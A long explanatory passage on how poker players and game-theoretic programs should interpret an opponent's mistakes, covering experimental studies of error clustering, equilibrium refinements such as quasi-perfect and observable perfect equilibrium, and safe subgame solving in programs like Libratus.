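A mistake can also be very rare without being a one-off. Suppose that one player in 1,000 makes errors in 30% of decisions, while everyone else makes them once in 100,000 decisions. An unknown player then has about a 0.03% chance of making an error in a given decision, but after one error the chance of another is about 29%. Trembles can therefore be arbitrarily rare and still predict more mistakes, if most of them come from a few careless players. Gonçalves and colleagues found differences of this kind between people in experiments.

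The formula treats all errors as the same kind, but a similar one covers two kinds. If a player makes one kind at rate t and another at rate u, seeing an error of the first kind changes the estimated chance of the second by the covariance of t and u, divided by the mean of t. The covariance is positive if players who often make one error also tend to make the other, but it can be negative. For example, someone who folds too many good hands is probably less likely than average to call with bad ones.

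Even a large rise in the chance of an error may not justify a different reply. In the centipede game, player 2 should continue only if the chance that player 1 will continue again is above 1/3. A rise in that chance from 3.9% to 23% is not enough, and even a player 1 known to be error-prone continues only 30% of the time.

### What the explanation changes in a zero-sum game

In the game with choices A and B, misreading the surprise can hurt a player who sticks to the equilibrium. If player 2 chooses B as planned but player 1 has chosen A, player 2 gets nothing. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium guarantee also holds against opponents whose errors come in clusters and opponents who make early errors as bait, so player 2 doesn't need to know why player 1 made a strange bet.

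The explanation still affects how much player 2 can win. The table shows player 2's average result after a bet of 1 in the clairvoyance game, depending on which hands player 1 bets this way.

| How often player 2 calls | Player 1 bets 1 only with losing hands | Player 1 bets 1 only with winning hands |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Half the time | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Two thirds of the time | +0.83 | −1.17 |
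| Always | +1.50 | −1.50 |

Calling half or two thirds of the time keeps the guarantee, so player 2 can choose between those rates based on a guess about player 1. Always calling or never calling can win more if the guess is right, but gives up the guarantee.

Deception works only against a player who reacts to it. Player 1 loses nothing by bluffing too often against an equilibrium player 2, so player 1 can use the extra bluffs to bait player 2 into calling every bet. If player 2 starts doing so, player 1 can stop bluffing and average 1 per hand instead of 1/3. If player 1 takes two hands to notice the change, player 1 loses a total of 2/3 over those hands and wins it back, on average, in a single hand without bluffing.

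## Do people who make one mistake tend to make another?

In experiments, people who make a mistake are several times more likely than others to make one on the next decision, though most of them still get that decision right. Gonçalves and colleagues measured this with choices between sums of money, which are simple enough to leave no doubt about what counts as a mistake.

### Two choices in a row

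In their first experiment, 225 adults in the UK picked balls marked with sums of money. In a one-stage problem, a box held two balls, marked £0.95 and £1.05 for example, and picking the lower sum was a mistake. In a two-stage problem, participants first picked one of two boxes and then a ball from that box. Picking the box with the lower top prize was a first-stage mistake. Each person faced 9 one-stage and 27 two-stage problems and received a bonus equal to the sum they picked in one of them, drawn at random.

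In a second experiment, another 225 people predicted these choices, and more accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning £3. For the two-stage problems, they predicted the other person's choice of ball separately for each box, supposing that person had picked that box.

| Choice | Actual mistakes | Predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage problem | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| First stage of two | 5.7% | 17.0% |
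| Second stage, after a correct first choice | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Second stage, after a first-stage mistake | 12.7% | 18.5% |

Mistakes were about 10 percentage points more common in the second stage after a first-stage mistake than in one-stage problems (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 16 points). But people who had just made a mistake still got about 87% of their next choices right. Someone who treated every first-stage mistake as a slip would have predicted most second choices correctly, but would have estimated the risk of another mistake at a fifth of its true level.

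Costly first mistakes were rarer than cheap ones, and players who made them were more likely to make a second mistake. The researchers estimated the chance of a second mistake at about 5% after a first one that gave up 10p and about 25% after one that gave up £1. A careful person may overlook a difference of 10p, but someone who overlooks £1 is probably paying little attention. If slips were independent, as Selten assumed, the size of the first mistake would not affect the chance of a second.

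If the same is true in poker, the cost of a mistake matters as well as the fact that it happened. In the clairvoyance game, player 1 gives up 0.67 by checking a winning hand but only 0.07 by betting 1 with it, so the check would be a stronger sign of further mistakes.

### Careless people or careless moments?

Gonçalves and colleagues explain their result as a selection effect, meaning that people who make a first mistake tend to be the more error-prone ones. The error-rate formula in the previous section uses the same reasoning.

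The researchers compared each person's record in the one-stage problems with their later record in the two-stage problems. The rate of one-stage mistakes correlated at 0.64 with the rate of first-stage mistakes and at 0.71 with the rate of second-stage mistakes. Most people never picked the lower sum, and the differences between people were too large to be due to chance.

They also fitted a model in which each person has a noise level λ between 0 and 1. The probability of picking the lower of two sums that differ by d pounds is

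1 / (1 + exp(d(1 − λ)/λ)).

A person with λ close to 0 almost never picks the lower sum, while a person with λ close to 1 picks almost at random. For anyone in between, mistakes become rarer as d grows, so a costly mistake is stronger evidence of a high noise level. The fitted model predicted second-stage mistakes 1.5% of the time after a correct first choice and 36% after a mistake. The first figure is close to the actual 1.8%, but the second is almost three times the actual 12.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the small number of mistakes per person, which makes individual noise levels hard to estimate.

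A moment's distraction could also cause two mistakes in a row, but it would not explain why people who made mistakes in the one-stage problems went on to make more in the two-stage problems. Some people were more careless than others throughout the experiment, but half of the participants finished within seven minutes, so the results don't show whether the same people would be careless a week later.

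Some of the first-stage mistakes may have been deliberate. Suppose one box holds £1.65 and £0.45, and the other holds £1.45 and £1.35. Picking the second box gives up £0.20 but protects against accidentally taking £0.45. People were more likely to pick the box with the lower top prize when its smaller prize was higher, which fits this explanation. But the precaution is worthwhile here only for someone who expects to pick the wrong ball more than 18% of the time, and participants did so at most 4.44% of the time in any one-stage problem. A poker player who dreads difficult decisions in the later rounds might take a similar precaution by betting everything early.

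### What observers learned from a mistake

The predictors expected far too many mistakes in general, but when told to suppose a first-stage mistake, they raised their predictions of a second one too little. The actual mistake rate was more than five times as high after a first-stage mistake as in one-stage problems. The predicted rate was only about 4 percentage points higher, a rise of less than a third. Gonçalves and colleagues calculated how far each first choice should have shifted the predicted odds of a mistake in the second. On a logarithmic scale, people's predictions shifted about one ninth as far.

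Of the 225 predictors, 29 gave first-stage mistakes a probability of zero every time. When the researchers asked them to suppose that such a mistake had happened, they still expected almost perfect play in the second stage. Their reasoning followed the slip assumption, and their predictions were badly wrong. The predictors who learned most had given first-stage mistakes an average probability of 20% to 30%. They raised their estimates by about 8 points, close to the true figure of 10.

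This experiment is good evidence against assuming that people's mistakes are independent, but it leaves out much of what makes poker difficult. The choosers had no opponent, could see all the sums and had nothing to gain by appearing careless. The task also left almost nothing to misunderstand, so their mistakes came mostly from inattention. Poker players also make mistakes from wrong beliefs about the game, and those mistakes may well be more persistent.

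### Bluffing habits in a simplified hold'em game

Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, studied a simple poker game with real opponents and hidden cards. They recruited 34 students who had played online poker (experts) and 42 who had not (novices). Each student played up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group. One player in each pair then won $50, and each player's chance of winning it equaled their final share of the chips.

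The deck held one ace and three kings, and each player received one card. The first player put in 1 chip and the second put in 2. The first player could then fold or bet 3 more, and the second player could fold or call with 2 more. An ace won the pot, and two kings split it. In equilibrium, the first player always bets with an ace and bets half the time with a king, while the second player always calls with an ace and calls three quarters of the time with a king. The players took turns acting first, a position worth 1/8 of a chip per hand.

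Folding an ace is an action mistake, since an ace can't lose. The experts never did it, while four novices did it nine times between them in 8,400 hands. But frequency mistakes were common in both groups, as the averages for players holding a king show.

| | Equilibrium | Experts, hands 1–100 | Experts, hands 101–200 | Novices, hands 1–100 | Novices, hands 101–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | 50% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 65.3% |
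| Calls | 75% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.0% |

Both groups bluffed too much. The novices bluffed less with practice, but the experts bluffed about as often in the second half as in the first. The experts had little reason to change, because an opponent who always called someone bluffing with 65.6% of kings would gain about 0.04 chips per hand compared with equilibrium. Over the 100 hands in which the bluffer acts first, that is about 4 chips, or $1 in expected prize money.

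Individual players differed widely from the averages. In the first 100 hands, 18 of the 34 experts and 30 of the 42 novices bet with kings at rates that differed significantly from equilibrium. If all the experts had played the equilibrium strategy, only about two would have differed that much by chance. Three novices bet with every king they received and called every bet. One other novice and one expert also called every bet.

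These habits were fairly stable. The correlation between players' betting rates with kings in the first half and in the second, calculated from the individual results, is about 0.58 for experts and 0.77 for novices. If every expert had kept the same habits, random variation alone would have lowered their correlation to a little below 0.9, so some of them must have changed how they played.

One expert bet with 26% of kings in the first half and 28% in the second. Another expert's rate fell from 72% to 16%. The second expert's opponent had called 88% of the time with a king in the first half, and bluffing loses money when that rate is above 75%. Bluffing less was therefore a sensible response, and anyone who still expected this player to bluff often would have been badly wrong.

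Van Essen and Wooders also obtained records of online play from 16 of the experts. Those who played a larger share of the hands they were dealt online tended to bluff more in the laboratory, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (p = 0.053). The laboratory game has the same equilibrium for everyone, so a player who brings in a looser or tighter style from elsewhere makes a frequency mistake.

But the evidence for this is thin. Four of the 16 records covered fewer than 100 hands, and one covered only 16 hands. The researchers also measured how often each player raised online when nobody else had yet bet, which is closer to bluffing in the laboratory game. That measure didn't predict laboratory bluffing.

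### Real games over months

Records from real games cover much longer periods, but they usually measure winnings instead of particular mistakes. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed a year of no-limit hold'em played online for money, using 456 million records, each covering one player in one hand. They took the players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and ranked them by winnings, adjusted for the number of hands and the size of their swings. They then repeated the ranking over the next six months for those who kept playing.

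Players in the worst tenth in the first period were there again in the second 18.5% of the time, and in the best tenth 5.2% of the time. If results were pure luck, both figures would be 10%. But the rank correlation between a player's results in the two periods was only about 0.13. Luck explains much of why it was so low. Many players played only a few hundred hands in the second period, and over so few hands a player can have the same weaknesses as before and still get very different results.

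Playing style also predicted later results. Potter van Loon and colleagues defined tightness by how rarely a player chose to put money in during the first round of betting. Players who were one standard deviation tighter than average in the first six months won about 2 big blinds more per 100 hands in the next six. The simplest explanation is that loose players stayed loose and kept losing money as a result, although they may also share other weaknesses. The games averaged about six players per table, so the results may not carry over fully to two-player poker.

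A player's style can also change within a session. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* reports that experienced players typically change how they play after a big pot, and in particular become less cautious after a big loss. Players call it "tilt" when they can no longer control their game by rational decisions. Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues (2020) say in *Tilt in Online Poker* that most players experience it. Tilt makes mistakes cluster in time even if all players are equally prone to it. A wild bet from someone who has just lost a big pot is therefore a reason to expect more wild bets soon, but a weaker reason to expect them next week.

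Habits may also differ from one stage of a game to another. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) shows that programs can identify individual chess players from their moves with high accuracy. But it also cites earlier work by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, in which accuracy fell when they left out the opening moves. A player may therefore be much harder to recognise from later moves than from the opening. Similarly, a poker player's habits in the first round of betting may be a poor guide to how they bluff in the last.

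## Which equilibrium should a player choose after seeing a mistake?

In the clairvoyance game, player 2 can call a bet of 1 with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and keep the full guarantee, because each of these probabilities belongs to an equilibrium strategy. Player 2 can even use different probabilities against different opponents. The choice matters only if player 1 makes the mistake of betting 1, so player 2 needs some view about mistakes in order to choose.

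Equilibrium refinements turn such views into rules. Most of them use vanishing trembles, as Selten's does, but they differ in who trembles, at which moves and by how much. In the clairvoyance game, these differences determine how often player 2 calls.

### Who trembles, and where

In Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, players allow for their own later mistakes, or trembles, as well as their opponent's. In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, both players can still tremble, but each plans as if they will make no more mistakes themselves. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) illustrates the difference with a one-player game. Going left gives a payoff of 0, and going right leads to a second choice between 0 and −1. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium requires the player to go left, because they might tremble at the second choice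 and get −1. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the player expects to choose 0 later, so going right is just as good.

In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm propose a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which only the poker program's opponent trembles because the program carries out its strategy exactly. The table shows the smallest probabilities that the usual methods of computing these equilibria allow.

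| Refinement | Who trembles | Whose later mistakes a player allows for | Smallest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfect | Both players | Both players' | ε for each move |
| Quasi-perfect | Both players | Only the opponent's | ε^k for each sequence of k moves by one player |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | Only the opponent | Only the opponent's | ε^k for each sequence of k moves by the opponent |

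Most theorists prefer quasi-perfect to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Mertens found a two-player voting game in which every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy. Quasi-perfect equilibria never use such strategies. However, ruling out dominated strategies is not enough. Farina describes a variant of Guess-the-Ace in which player 1 can still choose to hand over the money after a wrong guess, so guessing the ace is no longer dominated.

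The sizes of the trembles matter too. Farina and Sandholm give an example in which player 1 can take 2 at once or continue, and may then have to choose between 1 and −2. Suppose every sequence of moves must have a probability of at least ε, whatever its length. Player 1 does better by taking 2, so continues as rarely as possible, with probability 2ε, which leaves exactly ε for each of the two later choices. After continuing, player 1 therefore picks −2 half the time, even in the limit as ε approaches 0. If the minimum for a sequence of two moves is ε² instead, player 1 can continue with probability ε and then pick 1 almost every time.

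One-sided trembles are suitable only for zero-sum games. In another of Farina and Sandholm's examples, the program can settle for 0 or continue, and if it continues, the opponent chooses between 1 for both players and −1 for both. The opponent could threaten to choose −1 to make the program settle for 0. If the program might continue by accident, the opponent would have to plan for that and would choose 1, so the threat would not be credible. With one-sided trembles, the program never continues by accident, so the refinement allows the threat. This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games because no move can hurt both players.

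### Computing a refined strategy

An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game gives the best average result against the opponent's most damaging reply. To find a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, a program solves the same problem with an opponent who is forced to tremble:

max over x of [ min over y of xᵀAy ], with y_σ ≥ ε^|σ| for every sequence σ.

Here x is the program's strategy and y is the opponent's. Each entry y_σ is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's moves in the sequence σ, and |σ| is the number of those moves. The matrix A contains the program's payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the deals. Without the condition on y, the solution would be an ordinary equilibrium. Adding the same condition for x gives a quasi-perfect equilibrium. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium instead requires the probability of each sequence to be at least ε times that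 of the same sequence without its last move.

The inner minimisation is a linear program. Replacing it with its dual, an equivalent maximisation, turns the whole problem into one linear program that depends on ε. The refinement is the limit as ε goes to zero, so solving the program for a single small ε is not enough. Farina and Sandholm start with ε at one millionth and solve the program with the simplex method, which identifies a basis, the set of variables that determines the solution. They check whether that basis stays optimal for every smaller ε. If it doesn't, they divide ε by 1,000 and try again. Once they find a basis that does, they can calculate the limit exactly.

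When a mistake is followed by another decision, the probability of reaching that decision and the probability of reaching it and then making a particular move may both shrink to zero. Taking their limits separately leaves zero divided by zero, so the program has to divide the second probability by the first before taking the limit. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which both probabilities approach zero but their ratio approaches 1, so the player should make that move every time.

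The one-sided version is the easiest to compute because ε appears only in the linear program's objective, not in its constraints. This means a solution for one ε is a feasible starting point for the next. The table shows some of the times Farina and Sandholm report for finding player 1's strategy.

| Game | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | Trembling-hand perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, a small two-round game, with 13 ranks | 8 seconds | 43 seconds | 96 seconds |
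| Liar's dice | 27 seconds | 138 seconds | 662 seconds |
| Last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand | 20 minutes | Failed | Failed |

The hold'em position came from a match between the program Libratus and professionals, simplified to allow fewer bet sizes than Libratus considered. Even this single round had more than 21 million possible endings. Computing a refined strategy took 10 to 100 times as long as computing an ordinary equilibrium.

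Faster methods exist, but they give weaker guarantees. Poker programs often use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards moves that would have done better. Researchers have added trembles to CFR, but *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) notes that this does not guarantee an exact refinement, because the trembles would have to vanish in the limit. Keeping the trembles can be sensible if players make errors at a known rate. Farina and Gatti (2016) show in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* that their method also covers that case.

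### Do refined strategies win more?

Farina and Sandholm also tested whether one-sided quasi-perfect strategies beat weak opponents by more than ordinary equilibrium strategies do. They ran CFR for 10,000 iterations and used the strategies it produced along the way as opponents of many different strengths. The ordinary strategies came from two commercial linear programming solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX.

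The refined strategies usually won more than the solvers' ordinary equilibrium strategies. The difference was around 1% of the game's value or less in Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and far larger in Leduc poker. But in liar's dice, the solvers' strategies sometimes did better against the stronger opponents. An ordinary equilibrium strategy can exploit a particular opponent's mistakes if the solver happens to choose good replies in positions that equilibrium play never reaches.

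These opponents are a poor stand-in for people because CFR's early strategies contain many errors at once, and no one knows whether those errors resemble a human's. Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a "first smoke test" and leave trials against human players to later work. Still, the results show that the choice among equilibria can matter in games much larger than the clairvoyance game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) applies refinements to programs that recompute their strategy during a hand.

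### How trembles choose player 2's reply

Suppose player 2 calls a bet of 1 with probability a, where a is between 1/2 and 2/3. Player 1's mistake then costs 2/3 − a with a winning hand and 2a − 1 with a losing one, compared with the best move.

Now let player 1 be forced to bet 1 with probability at least w when holding a winning hand and at least l when holding a losing one. Player 1 is dealt each hand half the time, so these trembles cost player 1, and earn player 2, an average of

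½[w(2/3 − a) + l(2a − 1)] = ½[a(2l − w) + 2w/3 − l].

The result depends on whether w is more or less than twice l:

- If w is less than 2l, player 2 earns more by calling more often, so a = 2/3.
- If w is more than 2l, player 2 earns more by calling less often, so a = 1/2.
- If w is exactly 2l, every value from 1/2 to 2/3 earns the same.

Player 2 stays within this range because otherwise player 1 would profit by betting 1 on purpose. As long as the trembles are tiny, player 2 would lose much more to those deliberate bets than it could win from the trembles.

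The same result follows from player 2's beliefs. Player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding when the ratio of winning to losing hands among player 1's bets of 1 is 2 to 1. If w and l are equal, the forced bets contain too many losing hands to meet that ratio. But when player 2 calls two thirds of the time, player 1 earns the same with a winning hand by betting 1 as by betting 2. Player 1 can therefore bet 1 with more winning hands until the ratio reaches 2 to 1, and neither player can then gain by changing strategy.

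A program that uses the same minimum for both hands, as Farina and Sandholm's does, therefore returns a calling rate of 2/3. The definitions do not require the two minimums to be equal, so this result comes from the program's choice of trembles. Ganzfried said in an earlier version of the paper on observable perfect equilibrium that trembling-hand perfect, quasi-perfect and one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium all select 2/3. The current version shows that they allow every rate from 1/2 to 2/3.

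So to choose a reply using these refinements, we first have to decide whether player 1 is more than twice as likely to bet 1 by accident with a winning hand as with a losing one. We can't work that out from game theory, but we might be able to from records of how people play.

### Requiring only the mistake that happened

Ganzfried objects to assuming trembles everywhere. A player who has seen player 1 bet 1 knows that player 1 sometimes makes that bet, but has no evidence that player 1 makes every other possible mistake. Ganzfried's alternative, observable perfect equilibrium, assumes that the opponent plays as rationally as possible given the mistakes the player has seen.

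To find such an equilibrium, player 2 observes the bet and then considers versions of the game in which player 1 must make that bet with some small positive probability. Player 1's betting probabilities for the two hands, w and l, must add up to at least ε, but player 1 can divide the total between the hands in any way. Player 2's strategy is the limit of the equilibrium strategies for these games as ε goes to zero. Ganzfried proves that every two-player zero-sum game has an observable perfect equilibrium and that every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

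Since player 1 can choose which hand to make the mistake with, player 1 picks the one that costs less. Player 2 therefore chooses a to make the smaller of the two costs, 2/3 − a and 2a − 1, as large as possible. As a rises, the cost falls with a winning hand and rises with a losing one, so the best choice is where they are equal:

2/3 − a = 2a − 1, so 3a = 5/3 and a = 5/9.

With a calling rate of 5/9, player 2 gains 1/9 from the mistake whichever hand player 1 holds. No other calling rate guarantees as much. An informal passage in the paper misprints the rate as 5/6.

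Only a calling rate of 5/9 passes the test. If player 2 called less often, the mistake would cost player 1 less with losing hands than with winning ones, so player 1 would make it only with losing hands, and player 2 would want to call every time. If player 2 called more often, player 1 would make the mistake only with winning hands, and player 2 would want to fold every time. At 5/9, the mistake costs the same with either hand, so player 1 is willing to make it in the 2 to 1 ratio that makes player 2 willing to mix calls and folds.

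The choice matters more when players have more to bet. If each player had 10 left instead of 2, a bet of 1 would still be a mistake, but any calling rate a from 1/2 to 10/11 would be consistent with equilibrium. The two costs would then be 10/11 − a and 2a − 1, which are equal at a = 7/11. At that rate, Player 2 would gain at least 3/11 from each bet of 1, compared with 1/9 in the smaller game.

Player 2 can wait for a mistake to happen and then solve a linear program for it, rather than working out replies to every possible mistake in advance. As in the one-sided version, ε appears only in the quantity to maximise, and there are fewer trembles to include. Ganzfried expects this to make the calculation faster, but has not tested it on large games.

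### Costlier mistakes are rarer

Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978), a much older idea, also gives the answer 5/9. It assumes that players are far less likely to make a costlier mistake than a less costly one. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, call this a compelling assumption about behaviour. It matches one finding of Gonçalves and colleagues, that people in their experiment made costlier mistakes less often. But in the limit, a proper equilibrium makes the costlier of two mistakes infinitely rarer, even if it costs only a penny more.

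Applying the idea to poker requires deciding which mistakes to compare. An extensive-form proper equilibrium compares moves only within one information set. In the clairvoyance game, player 1's winning and losing hands are different information sets, so this version never compares betting 1 with a winning hand to betting 1 with a losing hand. Ganzfried shows that it allows every calling rate from 1/2 to 2/3.

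A normal-form proper equilibrium compares complete plans, such as "bet 1 with a winning hand and check with a losing one". If player 2 calls less than 5/9 of the time, the plans with a bet of 1 that give up the least expected value are those that bet 1 with a losing hand, so nearly all bets of 1 come from losing hands. If player 2 calls more often than that, nearly all come from winning hands. Player 2 can be willing to mix only when calling exactly 5/9 of the time, as in the observable perfect equilibrium.

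Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, compute this kind of equilibrium with a series of linear programs. Their method first finds the value of the game and identifies the opponent's mistakes that an equilibrium strategy can punish. Among the equilibrium strategies, it keeps those that maximize the opponent's smallest loss from any of these mistakes. It then repeats the process for any mistakes whose losses it can increase further.

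Their main example is Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Before she guesses, Bob can also give her a penny as a gift, which is a mistake. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Alice guesses at random if Bob gives her nothing but always guesses heads after a gift. If Bob has hidden the penny tails up, she then ends up with only the gift, when guessing at random would have earned her at least a penny and a half on average.

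In the normal-form proper equilibrium, Alice keeps guessing at random after the gift. She assumes that Bob, despite his mistake, is still rational enough to exploit a predictable guess. This is a clear case of the slip assumption. If Alice knew from experience that people who make such gifts usually hide their penny heads up, she would do better to guess heads.

Miltersen and Sørensen also give a more realistic interpretation of such a strategy. In another of their games, player 1 chooses between two positions. A mistake by player 2 gives player 1 a gain of 1 in the first position and 2 in the second. If player 1 always chose the second, player 2 could practise only for that position. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first position two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, so practising for either would reduce player 2's expected loss by the same amount. They compare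 this to expert chess players, who vary their openings to make it harder for opponents to prepare.

A poker player who calls 5/9 of the time similarly gives the opponent an equal reason to avoid betting 1 with either hand. This is useful against opponents who study their own mistakes and work first on the ones that lose them the most. It is less useful against opponents who don't know that betting 1 is a mistake.

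### The cases for 1/2 and 2/3

Ganzfried also considers an argument for calling half the time. A player who bets 1 probably doesn't know that 2 is the right size, and thinks the choice is between checking and betting 1. Player 2 could therefore use the equilibrium strategy for a smaller game with only those two options. In that game, player 2 should call half the time because the bet is the size of the pot.

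This has an advantage against an opponent who never bets 2. If player 2 calls half the time, the opponent can average at most 1/4 per hand. If player 2 calls two thirds of the time, the opponent can average 1/3, the full value of the game, by betting 1 with every winning hand and never bluffing. But if the opponent plays the smaller game perfectly, betting 1 with every winning hand and half of losing hands, the opponent averages 1/4 however often player 2 calls.

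In the rival argument, player 1 knows about betting 2 but doesn't realise that checking is sometimes right. Player 2 should then worry mainly about bets of 1 with winning hands, and can call them up to two thirds of the time before they become more profitable for player 1 than betting 2. Ganzfried finds this assumption less natural, since most people know to check some weak hands but may not know how much to bet.

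Another problem with the argument for 2/3 is that it implies player 2 should call every bet of 1. If player 1 could not check, player 1 would have to bet with every losing hand, and in the equilibrium of that game all bets of 1 would come from losing hands. Player 2 stops at two thirds only because calling more often would give up the guarantee in the original game.

In both arguments, the bet of 1 is evidence about how player 1 thinks. A player who doesn't know the right bet size will probably choose the wrong one again, so the argument for 1/2 is based on a lasting weakness. The argument for 5/9 doesn't require this explanation, because it is based only on the worst case.

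### What a definite belief would do

The next table shows how much player 2 gains from a bet of 1, compared with player 1's best move with the same hand. The last column assumes that winning and losing hands are equally likely.

| How often player 2 calls | Winning hand | Losing hand | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +0.67 | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| 1/2 | +0.17 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 5/9 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
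| 2/3 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| Always | −0.33 | +1.00 | +0.33 |

If player 2 has a definite belief about the hands behind the bet, calling 5/9 of the time is almost never the best choice. When winning hands are less than 2/3 likely, calling more often increases player 2's average gain, so the best equilibrium strategy is to call 2/3 of the time and the best strategy overall is to call every time. When winning hands are more than 2/3 likely, the best equilibrium strategy is to call 1/2 of the time and the best strategy overall is never to call. When the chance is exactly 2/3, every row of the table gives an average gain of 0.11, so the choice doesn't matter.

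The case for 5/9 therefore depends on player 2 having no useful belief about the cards. Ganzfried accepts this, and says that a player with past hands, data on other players or any other model of the opponent should use that information instead of simply following an equilibrium. Refinements are for players without such information. Player 2 may have none after an unfamiliar opponent's first strange bet, but after the tenth, player 2 has probably seen some of the opponent's cards.

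Observable perfect equilibrium also does not treat one mistake as evidence that a player will make others. In the two-round clairvoyance game, suppose player 1 opens with 1.50 instead of about 0.62. Player 2 would adjust to the opening bet player 1 actually made, but would still expect player 1 to choose the second bet as rationally as possible. If the second bet were also a mistake, player 2 could recompute the strategy only after seeing it. The experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues suggests that this approach underestimates the risk of a second mistake.

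Even a weak suspicion can help player 2 choose a calling frequency between 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose player 2 thinks that 90% of bets of 1 come from winning hands. Calling half the time then gains 0.15 per bet on average, compared with 0.11 at 5/9 and 0.03 at 2/3. Never calling would gain 0.50 but would give up the guarantee.

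## How do poker programs treat mistakes made earlier in the same hand?

Strong poker programs usually count an opponent's earlier mistake as money already won and don't use it to predict the opponent's next move. They have to respond to such mistakes during the hand because two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any program to work out every reply in advance.

A program first solves a simplified game that allows only a few bet sizes and groups similar hands together. The solution, called a blueprint, covers the whole game but is less detailed in the later rounds. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe the blueprint of their program Libratus, which sorted 55 million possible hands in the third betting round into 2.5 million groups.

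Subgame solving means computing a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of a hand once play has reached a given point. In poker, a subgame starts from a particular sequence of bets and face-up cards and includes every combination of hidden hands the players could still hold. Earlier mistakes matter when the program decides how to handle the opponent's range, which it must do to solve the subgame.

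### The risk of trusting the blueprint

The simplest method, called unsafe subgame solving, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far and works out the opponent's range with Bayes' rule. In the clairvoyance game, this range leaves player 2 indifferent between calling and folding to a bet of 2, so the solver may return "always call", which loses heavily to an opponent who never bluffs. After a bet of 1, the method gives no range.

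*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show how badly the method can fail. Only player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can either sell the coin, for +0.50 if it landed heads and −0.50 if tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives player 1 a win of 1 and is never sensible.

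Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on then earns player 1 as much as selling, whichever way the coin landed, so player 1 averages zero. If tails were the valuable side instead, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The right probability depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling, even though player 2 guesses only when player 1 has not sold.

Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 plays on 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. By Bayes' rule, 60% of the coins still in play are heads, so under unsafe solving player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can then always sell heads for 0.50 and always play tails for 1, averaging 0.75. Even the blueprint's poor strategy for player 2, which guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, would have limited player 1 to 0.50.

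### A guaranteed alternative for every hand

Safe subgame solving avoids assuming a range by giving the opponent an extra choice. The basic version, called resolving, has four steps:

1. For each hand the opponent might hold, calculate the most the opponent could win from this point on against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, player 1 could win 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails.
2. Build a modified subgame, called a gadget game, that starts by dealing the opponent a hand at random. The probabilities depend on the cards and the program's own earlier play, but not on the opponent's choices.
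3. Let the opponent either take the amount from step 1 and stop, or enter the subgame.
4. Solve the gadget game and use the program's part of the solution for the rest of the real hand.

The program could always keep playing the blueprint, which would make entering worth no more than stopping. A solution must do at least as well, so the opponent can't earn more with any hand than against the blueprint. This holds for any range the opponent brings into the subgame, including one that results from mistakes. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) restates the guarantee that every equilibrium of the gadget game gives a strategy no more exploitable in the full game than the blueprint.

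In Coin Toss, let h be the probability that player 2 guesses heads, and suppose player 2 never forfeits. Playing on then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2h with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. Resolving requires these averages to be at most 0 and 0.50, respectively, so h can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. But the blueprint also meets both limits, so resolving may return a strategy that still forfeits a quarter of the time.

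A later version, max-margin solving, looks for the largest improvement over the blueprint it can guarantee against every hand. The improvements are 2h − 1 against heads and 1.5 − 2h against tails, which are equal at h = 5/8. Player 1's best reply is then to sell heads for 0.50 and play tails for 0.25, which averages 0.375.

"Safe" means only that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* gives an extreme example from rock-paper-scissors. If the blueprint always throws rock, both resolving and max-margin solving return the same strategy, because any other would do worse against an opponent who has chosen scissors.

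### Counting what the opponent gave up

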